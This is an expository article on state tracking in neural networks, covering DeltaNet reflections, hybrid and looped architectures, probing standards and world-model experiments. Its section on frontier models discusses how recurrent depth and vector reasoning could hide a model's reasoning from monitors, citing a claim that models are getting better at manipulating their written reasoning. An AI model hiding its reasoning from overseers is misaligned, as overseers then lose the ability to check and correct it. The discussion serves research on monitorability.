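The proof fails if the matrices A(i) depend on the input and move numbers between coordinates. Suppose the state lists which ball is in each cup. A swap then corresponds to a matrix that exchanges two entries, and multiplying the matrices composes the swaps. With five cups, computing this product is the S5 word problem. When Merrill and colleagues made the S4 model's transition matrix depend on the input, the model learned to compose permutations with a single layer.

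Training can still be parallelized after this change. If one update turns h into Ah + b and the next turns h into A′h + b′, the two together turn h into (A′A)h + (A′b + b′), which is an update of the same form. An associative scan can therefore combine the updates in parallel. The updates in an ordinary recurrent network are nonlinear, and two of them do not usually combine into one that is equally simple.

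Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer with transitions of this kind. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, describes its use in Qwen3-Next, an open language model, and gives the update as follows:

S(i) = α(i) [S(i−1) − β(i) S(i−1)k(i)k(i)ᵀ] + β(i) v(i)k(i)ᵀ

The state S is a matrix that serves as memory. The key k is a unit vector that serves as an address, and Sk is the value stored there. The layer removes a share β of that value and writes the same share of a new value v. The number α controls how much of the old memory the layer keeps. The network computes k, v, α and β from the current input.

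In effect, each update multiplies the old memory by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, then scales the result by α and adds the new value. Multiplying by I − βkkᵀ leaves every direction perpendicular to k unchanged and scales the direction of k by 1 − β. If β is 2, that factor is −1, so the matrix is a reflection.

A swap is a reflection too. Suppose the memory is a single row that lists balls 1 to 5 in order. To swap cups 1 and 2, the layer can use the key (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 with α = 1 and write no new value.

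| Write strength β | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The key picks out the difference between the two cups' contents. At β = 1 the layer erases this difference, so no later step can recover which ball was which. At β = 2 it reverses the difference, which swaps the balls.

DeltaNet originally limited β to values from 0 to 1, so the eigenvalue 1 − β could not be negative. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its special directions. According to Steifer's summary, Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a linear recurrent network with finite precision and only positive eigenvalues cannot track parity. A negative eigenvalue makes the light switch easy to track, because one number can change sign at every flip. They also proved that products of matrices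 of the form I − βkkᵀ are enough to learn any regular language.

One reflection per token is enough for a story in which each token is a swap. A permutation of five balls can take four swaps, so a token that encodes a permutation may need several reflections. DeltaProduct, a later design, allows several updates per token. How the text is written can also matter. Steifer shows that a Gated DeltaNet layer restricted to β at most 1 can track the parity of a string of bits if the string contains every bit twice.

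### Learning to track state by predicting the next token

These constructions show that suitable weights exist. The prediction argument also requires next-token training to find them, but most experiments on permutations instead give the network the correct state after every event. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, brought the S5 problem closer to language modelling by writing it as a record of an interactive Python session, in which some commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. The print statements never show the full arrangement, because that would let a model ignore everything before the latest print.

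They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When the commands were swaps, accuracy fell quickly as the prints became less frequent, even though the least frequent setting still had one print per four commands. When each command was a full permutation, the model did not learn the task.

They then trained three models with 280 million parameters from scratch on 15,000 sessions of full permutations. One was a transformer, and the other two were versions of DeltaNet, one with eigenvalues limited to [0, 1] and the other with eigenvalues extended to [−1, 1]. The training sessions grew from 8 to 64 commands, with at most eight commands between prints. On sessions of 128 commands with a print after every 16, only the extended DeltaNet tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs.

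Siems and colleagues also found that this model did the tracking in one head in layer 12. That head consistently set β to 2, as the reflection argument predicts, and its keys lay in a much smaller subspace than those of any other head. The researchers gradually reduced the range of β in one head at a time until its eigenvalues could no longer be negative. The model's accuracy dropped sharply when they restricted this head and did not change when they restricted any other.

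This is probably the best evidence so far for the fourth reply. The model learned from next-token prediction with sparse reveals, it worked on longer sessions than it had trained on, and the researchers linked its success to a particular mechanism. But its training text consisted entirely of permutations. The hybrid in the StateBench tests was pretrained on ordinary text and code, and it still performed at chance on swaps. Siems and colleagues note that better state tracking on artificial tasks has so far brought only modest gains on general language benchmarks.

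### When the text does not report every event

The Python sessions show every rearrangement, but real code often leaves out information needed to determine the state. A program may branch on a random number or on a reply from another computer. A model may guess the effect of a computationally intensive loop instead of tracing it, or it may have to infer a program's input from its output. In these cases the best a model can do is track a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states.

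Siems and colleagues give the example of a program that swaps the two elements of a list with probability one half. An observer's belief starts as (1, 0), meaning the original order is certain, and becomes (1/2, 1/2) after the possible swap. If the program then prints the first element and it has not changed, the observer rules out the swapped order, which leaves (1/2, 0), and rescales to (1, 0).

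A linear recurrent layer can do everything here except the rescaling, because the number to divide by depends on the belief itself. Without rescaling, the remaining probability halves each time the program repeats the two commands. After 150 repetitions it is 2^−150, too small for the usual 32-bit number format. Doubling the state after every print would fix this example but not the general problem, because a second print with no swap in between rules nothing out, so the state needs no doubling. Siems and colleagues construct sequences on which the natural linear representation of a belief shrinks exponentially. A nonlinear recurrent network can rescale the belief at every step.

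Recurrent models that train in parallel are therefore suited to tracking worlds whose events are all reported in the text. A novel often leaves the reader to guess what happened between chapters. To track its world, these models may also need the nonlinear functions between their layers, and the number of layers is fixed.

### Why hybrids keep some attention

A recurrent layer has a memory of fixed size, while attention can look up any earlier token. Steifer's task requires both tracking state and recalling an earlier token. The model receives a string of n bits and then an address j, and must output whether bit j differs from the parity of the whole string. The task is a simplified version of requests such as listing all the events in a server log that happened while a certain user was logged in.

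A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can solve this task at constant precision without a scratchpad, if its width grows with the logarithm of the input length. The recurrent layer tracks the parity, and the attention layers find the bit. A network with only attention layers needs a scratchpad whose length grows as a power of the input length.

A network with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs a memory of at least n − 1 bits. After it reads the string but before it reads the address, its memory must hold enough information to give the right answer for every possible address. Different strings produce at least 2^(n−1) different lists of answers, so the memory needs at least that many possible states. An unlimited scratchpad after the prompt does not help, because the network cannot write down information that its memory no longer holds. Neither lower bound depends on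 a conjecture.

Two open models follow this design. Qwen3-Next's 48 layers alternate between runs of Gated DeltaNet and attention, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid replaces most of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet.

A recurrent model that predicts perfectly must hold everything relevant in its state, but a hybrid might not, because it can read the list of swaps again when answering a question.

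### Loops over depth and loops over the text

People also use "recurrent" for transformers that run some of their layers several times on the same input. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from September 2026, uses a four-layer network as an example of such a looped transformer. If the data go through layers 2 and 3 three times, the order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the four layers perform eight layers' worth of computation.

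*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* argues that this kind of recurrence does not let a model track state indefinitely. The paper classifies recurrent designs by whether the loop runs over the network's depth, the steps of the input, or both, and by how many input tokens the network processes per step of recurrence. The table describes the main types and their consequences for the swap story.

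| Design | Tokens per recurrent step | Can a fixed design track at every length? | Can it train on the whole text in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | more than one | no, if TC0 differs from NC1 | yes |
| Recurrence between blocks of text | more than one | yes | only within a block |
| Deep layers feed shallow layers at the next token | one | yes | no |
| State passed along within a layer | one | S4 and Mamba no, extended DeltaNet yes | yes, if the update is linear |
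| Several unwritten "thoughts" per token | less than one | depends on the design | generally no |

In a looped transformer, all positions go through the loop together. The network can use the arrangement after the fourth swap to compute the arrangement after the fifth only if it computed the fourth earlier in the loop. A fixed number of loops therefore has the same limit as a fixed number of layers.

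However, the number of loops can grow with the text. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is a looped transformer that does this, running a block of eight layers log2 n times. Looping suits this task because every round of merging applies the same rule. Astral Codex Ten points out that looping is a poor substitute for extra layers for storing knowledge, because repeating layers adds no parameters.

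A shortage of depth can also matter in short texts. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* discusses a story about Fred, who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In an experiment on Gemma2-9B, the vector for "bank" was ambiguous in the early layers and came to represent a river bank only in later ones. The early layers at the following tokens could not use that result, so a model asked whether Fred would find an ATM there could answer as if the bank were a financial institution. A loop over input steps sends the result back to the early layers of the next token, whereas running more layers at each position does not.

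Such a loop makes training slower. A fully recurrent network needs 100,000 successive steps to process a text of 100,000 tokens, while a network that passes a state between blocks of 1,000 tokens needs 100. The second network can merge the swaps within each block in parallel and pass on only the resulting arrangement, which may be a reasonable compromise.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* concludes that a model can't be trained in parallel over the text if it must track state indefinitely under an arbitrary update rule. A model with linear updates can track the swap story and still be trained in parallel because the story's state is so simple. Any world with a finite number of states has a linear update if the network uses one coordinate per state, but for 50 independent light switches that means about 10^15 coordinates. The switches and the balls in cups have much more compact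 representations, but a complicated program may not.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also reason in steps without writing words. COCONUT, a 2024 method, feeds a model's internal vector back in as its next input in place of a token. Sheffield and colleagues also discuss full-bandwidth transformers, a 2026 design that, throughout the text, passes vectors from step to step alongside the written tokens.

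A large model's vector can hold thousands of times as many bits as a token, so one vector can easily hold the arrangement of 20 balls, which takes at least four tokens to write. But the number of steps still has to grow with the length of the story. If a model always takes five unwritten steps before it answers, its depth is still fixed, though five or six times larger.

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, is a partial example of a recurrent model. It starts with a canvas of random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds, passing both tokens and vectors from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) estimates that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can read what passes between rounds, and 1.1 times if someone can. In practice, the model usually stops after 12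 to 16 rounds.

Engels and colleagues found that the vectors were fairly readable. Restricting each vector to the information in its eight most probable tokens did not lower the model's benchmark scores, and most of the probable tokens were guesses at nearby parts of the final text. They caution that this readability depends on how Google built and trained the model, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make such vectors harder to read. For state tracking, the limit of 48 rounds matters more than readability, because the depth within one canvas is still fixed and the bound therefore applies.

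### What is known about frontier models

Companies publish little about the architecture of their strongest models. In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that the loops make up only part of the architecture. According to OpenAI researchers, the company limited the use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible.

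Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X on Wednesday, 2 September, saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Sheffield and colleagues quote his statement that the depth of OpenAI's "present frontier models, including Astra" is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

OpenAI has never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has, so this gives only a ratio, not an absolute depth. Astral Codex Ten uses 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra as an illustration, but both numbers are guesses. If Pachocki's description is right, Astra's loops add only a limited number of layers. If twice the depth doubled the number of rounds in a scan from ten to 20, the scan could cover a million events instead of 1,000, but each pass would still have a fixed depth. The bound would then still apply to Astra, which would need written reasoning to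 track five balls through stories of every length.

Kahn reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its precedent and extend the technique until a model's reasoning no longer appears in text. The technique is attractive because it can save computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less.

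Written reasoning may also become less informative even if the architecture stays the same. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring written reasoning, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much more capable without writing it out.

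Recurrence over the text would go further than Astra's loops appear to, because a model could follow 1,000 swaps without writing down any of the arrangements. A limit on opaque serial depth might not rule this out. If a linear layer has 128 by 128 transition matrices, a scan over a million tokens takes 20 rounds of matrix multiplication, each with about eight successive operations, for a total of about 160. A nonlinear recurrent network would need at least a million successive operations. The linear layer could therefore track the balls with little opaque depth, and an observer would have to look for the arrangement in its activations.

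## What counts as tracking state internally

People who accept every theorem and experiment described so far can still disagree about whether a language model tracks state, because they may mean different things by the phrase. One person may say that a network tracks a board game if the position can be found in its activations. Another may require the network to compute each position by applying the latest move to the previous one, and conclude that it isn't tracking anything because it never does this.

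### Four standards

Researchers rely on at least four standards, usually without naming them.

| Standard | What it requires | What the bound implies |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe can find the state in the activations. | If length is unlimited, no single vector can go on holding the product of a random A5 sequence. |
| Causal | Altering the representation of the state changes the output to match. | There is no separate limit, but nobody can alter a state that the network has not computed. |
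| Accurate | The output is right over a stated range of lengths. | The claim fails for S5 if the range is "every length". The bound excludes no particular finite range. |
| Updated | The network stores the state and revises it after each event. | One pass through L layers allows at most L successive updates. |

The limits on the readable and accurate standards depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. The limit on the updated standard follows from the order of the layers, so it doesn't need that conjecture. It also applies beyond the five-ball task. By the updated standard, even the idealised transformer that counts flips doesn't track the light switch, although its answers are right at every length. A critic who uses the updated standard hardly needs complexity theory, and a supporter who uses the readable standard at short lengths can ignore it.

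A probe can find information that the network never uses, and it can also miss information that is present. In some of the scan-only models that Li and colleagues trained, a linear probe recovered the full arrangement increasingly well from deeper layers but could not recover its parity from any layer, even though the arrangement determines the parity.

### Board positions in Othello models

The best-known evidence for the readable and causal standards comes from Othello, where players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over their opponent's discs. In a 2022 study, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained transformers only on lists of moves. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) re-examined two of these models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both predicted legal moves well, and probes could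 read the board from their activations.

The original study also tested the causal standard by editing the activations so that a probe would read a different board. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board. The researchers needed nonlinear probes to read the discs as black or white. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe was enough if it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The information was already in a simple format, but the earlier probes were trained to read colour instead of ownership.

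The depth bound is irrelevant to these results because a game of Othello has at most 60 moves. The results also do not show how the network computes the board. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 forum post arguing that an Othello model had learned a "bag of heuristics". A board computed by many special-purpose rules can still be readable, and editing it can change the predicted moves.

### Belief states inside small transformers

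Shai and colleagues connect the Othello findings to the prediction argument. They reason that in a game where both players see everything, the board determines the distribution of future moves, so the board is the belief state that an optimal predictor needs. Their own 2024 experiments used much smaller worlds, for which they could calculate the correct belief after every sequence.

One of these worlds, a hidden Markov model called Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that different sequences produce form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next token, then used linear regression to map its final vectors, of 64 numbers each, to the correct beliefs. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the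 inputs worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every vector at the centre of the triangle, which shows that it had not imposed the pattern itself.

In a second world, called RRXOR, the source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. A reader who starts at an unknown point can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, and succeeded only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but were much less related to differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

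The prediction argument can explain this pattern. The final vector only has to produce the next token, so distinctions that matter for later tokens can disappear from it. Later positions can still use the earlier layers, where parts of those distinctions survive. Joining layers also gives a regression more inputs, which should make some improvement easier. Still, whether RRXOR meets the readable standard depends on which layers the probe reads, and a researcher who probed one layer at a time would have concluded that the belief was missing.

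These worlds had only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues note that for board games or natural language, a full belief would need more dimensions than the network's vectors have, so a network could hold it only in compressed form. In 2026, Balcells and colleagues reported belief-state geometry in large open models reading long sequences generated by hidden Markov models. These networks were larger, but the sequences were still simpler than ordinary text.

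### How attention approximates a recursive update

Finding a belief in a network does not show how the network computed it. Bayes' rule computes each new belief recursively from the previous one, whereas attention processes all earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 computes beliefs without this recursion.

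Call the hidden states red, green and blue. With one of their settings, the source stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the token of its new state with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. The network's attention layer roughly computes

belief = starting belief + the sum of one correction per token

where each correction is the change in belief that this token would justify if it were the only one the reader had seen. The evidence goes stale as the source moves on, so each correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55 per step. For the text "red, green", the arithmetic is as follows.

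| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correction from "red", one step old | +0.15 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Correction from "green" | −0.13 | +0.27 | −0.13 |
| Sum | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Exact belief from Bayes' rule | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The sum only approximates the exact belief, and the error can grow. After a long run of "red" tokens, the sum gives red a probability of 0.93, while the exact belief levels off at 0.82. The feed-forward network that follows attention then transforms the approximate pattern into one that closely matches the exact beliefs.

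Piotrowski and colleagues checked this account against the trained weights. Attention depended almost entirely on distance and decayed at the predicted rate, and the vectors it added pointed towards the three corners of the triangle. The formula fitted best when the probability of emitting the state's own token was between 0.2 and 0.6. It also predicts that if the source moves to each of the other states with probability above 1/3, the factor becomes negative and the corrections alternate in sign. A single attention head should not be enough in that case, because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did perform worse, and adding a second head that pushed in the opposite direction solved the problem.

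In a one-layer network, the finished belief appears only after the attention step, so no position can read the belief at another position. The network must compute each belief afresh from the tokens. It therefore meets the readable standard without ever updating a stored belief.

This method works because each token is informative by itself. In RRXOR, a single earlier token reveals nothing about the current hidden state, so its correction is zero, even though several tokens together can reveal the state exactly. The same problem arises with the five balls, because in a sequence of uniformly random permutations, knowing only one leaves all 120 final arrangements equally likely. A network that adds up separate corrections would therefore have no information about where the balls are. It has to combine the events with each other, as a scan does.

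### Recomputing a state or storing it

A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token, so it does not need to select in advance which information to keep. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* gives this as the main reason for the architecture's success, since searching the history can often replace maintaining a state. Similarly, a shopkeeper can report the day's takings correctly either by updating a running total after every sale or by keeping the receipts and adding them up when asked. With the second method, there is no total until someone asks for it.

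One can reasonably deny that the second shopkeeper is tracking the takings. The work grows with the pile of receipts, and a transformer has to do the equivalent work in a fixed number of layers. Two questions can also trigger separate computations with conflicting results. In the paper's example, a user asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses. Its replies put the number below 60, then below 41, then above 70. A player who had chosen a number and remembered it would not answer this way.

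But the model did not need a stored number to play well. According to the paper, it could have given answers consistent with its earlier ones, all of which were in the text. It failed because it recomputed the range of possible numbers incorrectly. Had it done so correctly every time, nobody could have told from the answers whether it had stored a number. The prediction argument concerns only what the outputs depend on, and the second shopkeeper's answer depends on every sale. The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because a transformer keeps intermediate results along with the text, like subtotals pencilled on the receipts.

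Whether recomputation counts as tracking state depends on the claim. It is enough to support the claim that a model's answers reflect the state of the world in the text, but not the claim that the model maintains a representation of that world as it reads. Nor is it enough for an observer who wants to read that representation before anyone asks a question. Tang and colleagues' probes on the boxes task show the practical difference, since they mainly recovered the contents of the box being asked about.

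The associative scan falls between the two. Many of its intermediate results are rules for rearranging the balls, not arrangements, and such a rule contains more information than tracking one ball requires. A network that follows ball A step by step only needs to distinguish five cups. In the scan, the result for a block in the middle of the story has to specify where the ball would end up from each of the five cups, because the ball's position at the start of the block has not yet been computed.

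Blocks that reach back to the start, however, do determine the arrangement, and the scan builds on them. At the seventh swap, its last round combines the effect of swaps 1 to 3 with that of swaps 4 to 7. The effect of swaps 1 to 3 amounts to the arrangement after the third swap, so this round takes a state and updates it by four events at once. It seems fair to call the blocks that reach the start states and the others ingredients. On that reading, a scan satisfies the readable, causal and accurate standards within its range, and misses the updated standard only because it advances by blocks instead of single events.

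### Conclusions that form in deep layers

A stored state is useful only if later computation can reach it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* argues that transformers often fail to meet this condition, as in the story of Fred and the bank. That example is based on an experiment in *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024).

In one experiment, Gemma-2-9b, an open model, received short texts with a cue such as "I am holding a fishing rod" and an ambiguous word such as "bank", and had to answer a question about the word's meaning. Other texts renamed a country's capital or revealed the gender of someone in a given profession. Each question had two versions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and the model had to get both right. It performed at ceiling on the plain texts, but inserting up to five unrelated sentences lowered its accuracy sharply.

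Lepori and colleagues explain the errors as a race between two processes. The vector for "bank" incorporates the cue while the vectors for the question incorporate "bank". If the second process finishes first, the question's vectors incorporate an unresolved meaning. The timing fits this account, since the model's eventual answer became identifiable at about layer 20, roughly halfway through. Blocking attention to the cue lowered accuracy when done in the early layers but had no effect in the later ones.

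They then took the vector for "bank" from a deep layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the model again. Accuracy rose on all three kinds of text. It rose about as much when they kept the inserted vector fixed through the layers in between, so extra processing doesn't explain the gain. The right meaning was evidently present in the model, but it was computed in too late a layer to be used in answering the question. The size of the gain is less certain, because they tried many combinations of layers for each item and counted the item as correct if any combination worked. Adding random noise, also with many attempts, helped far less.

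Supporters can reply that a result computed in a deep layer is still available to later tokens, though only in higher layers. If a meaning is settled in layer 20, attention at every later token can read it from layer 21 upwards, and Gemma still has about half its layers left at that point. The words about fishing also remain in the text, so the model can work out the meaning again at later tokens. This reply is convincing for a single inference, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* itself says that newer models make this error much less often. But the reply also shows that a model must learn to delay its answer until the information has arrived, and Lepori and colleagues' model had already committed itself by then.

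The reply is weaker for long chains of dependent events, because each result passed upward uses up a layer.

### Whether the network treats equal states alike

A network that recomputes its state from the history may give different answers for two histories that lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues designed tests for this. Their compression test takes two sequences that end in the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that end in different states and checks whether the model allows, after the first, the continuations that are valid there but not after the second.

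They show that a model that always predicts correctly which next tokens are possible must pass both tests. A model that is nearly always right may still fail them. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts only legal moves until a column fills up. It is right in more than 99% of positions but contains no information about the board.

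"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" includes a realistic test of transformers trained to predict the next turn in directions made from Manhattan taxi rides. The street map had 4,580 intersections, and each state consisted of the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks.

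| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. By the readable standard, all three models track the taxi. The model trained on random walks also distinguishes almost perfectly between different states, as the prediction argument would lead us to expect. But when two routes lead to the same place with the same destination, it allows different continuations half the time. The depth bound probably doesn't explain this, since every training route had fewer than 100 turns.

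The compression test is strict, because one mismatched continuation counts as a failure. The result also depends on the cut-off for counting a continuation as allowed (a probability of 1% per token). But the errors don't look random. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from routes generated by the random-walk model, the map contained streets running in impossible directions. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much more accurate.

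The incoherence had practical consequences. The model trained on shortest routes reached its destination by a valid route 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, its success rate fell to 69%. The model trained on random walks still succeeded 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns.

Large language models showed a similar gap in 2024. GPT-4 solved all of a set of small seating puzzles when the clues determined the answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression when different clues left the same arrangements open. Tang and colleagues used stories about hats to find a related weakness in other models.

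A transformer can be coherent, however. The Othello model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after the researchers forced unusual moves. The one trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that led to the same board as different, and broke down as soon as the researchers forced such moves. The two models had scored about equally on the older tests, including the board probe.
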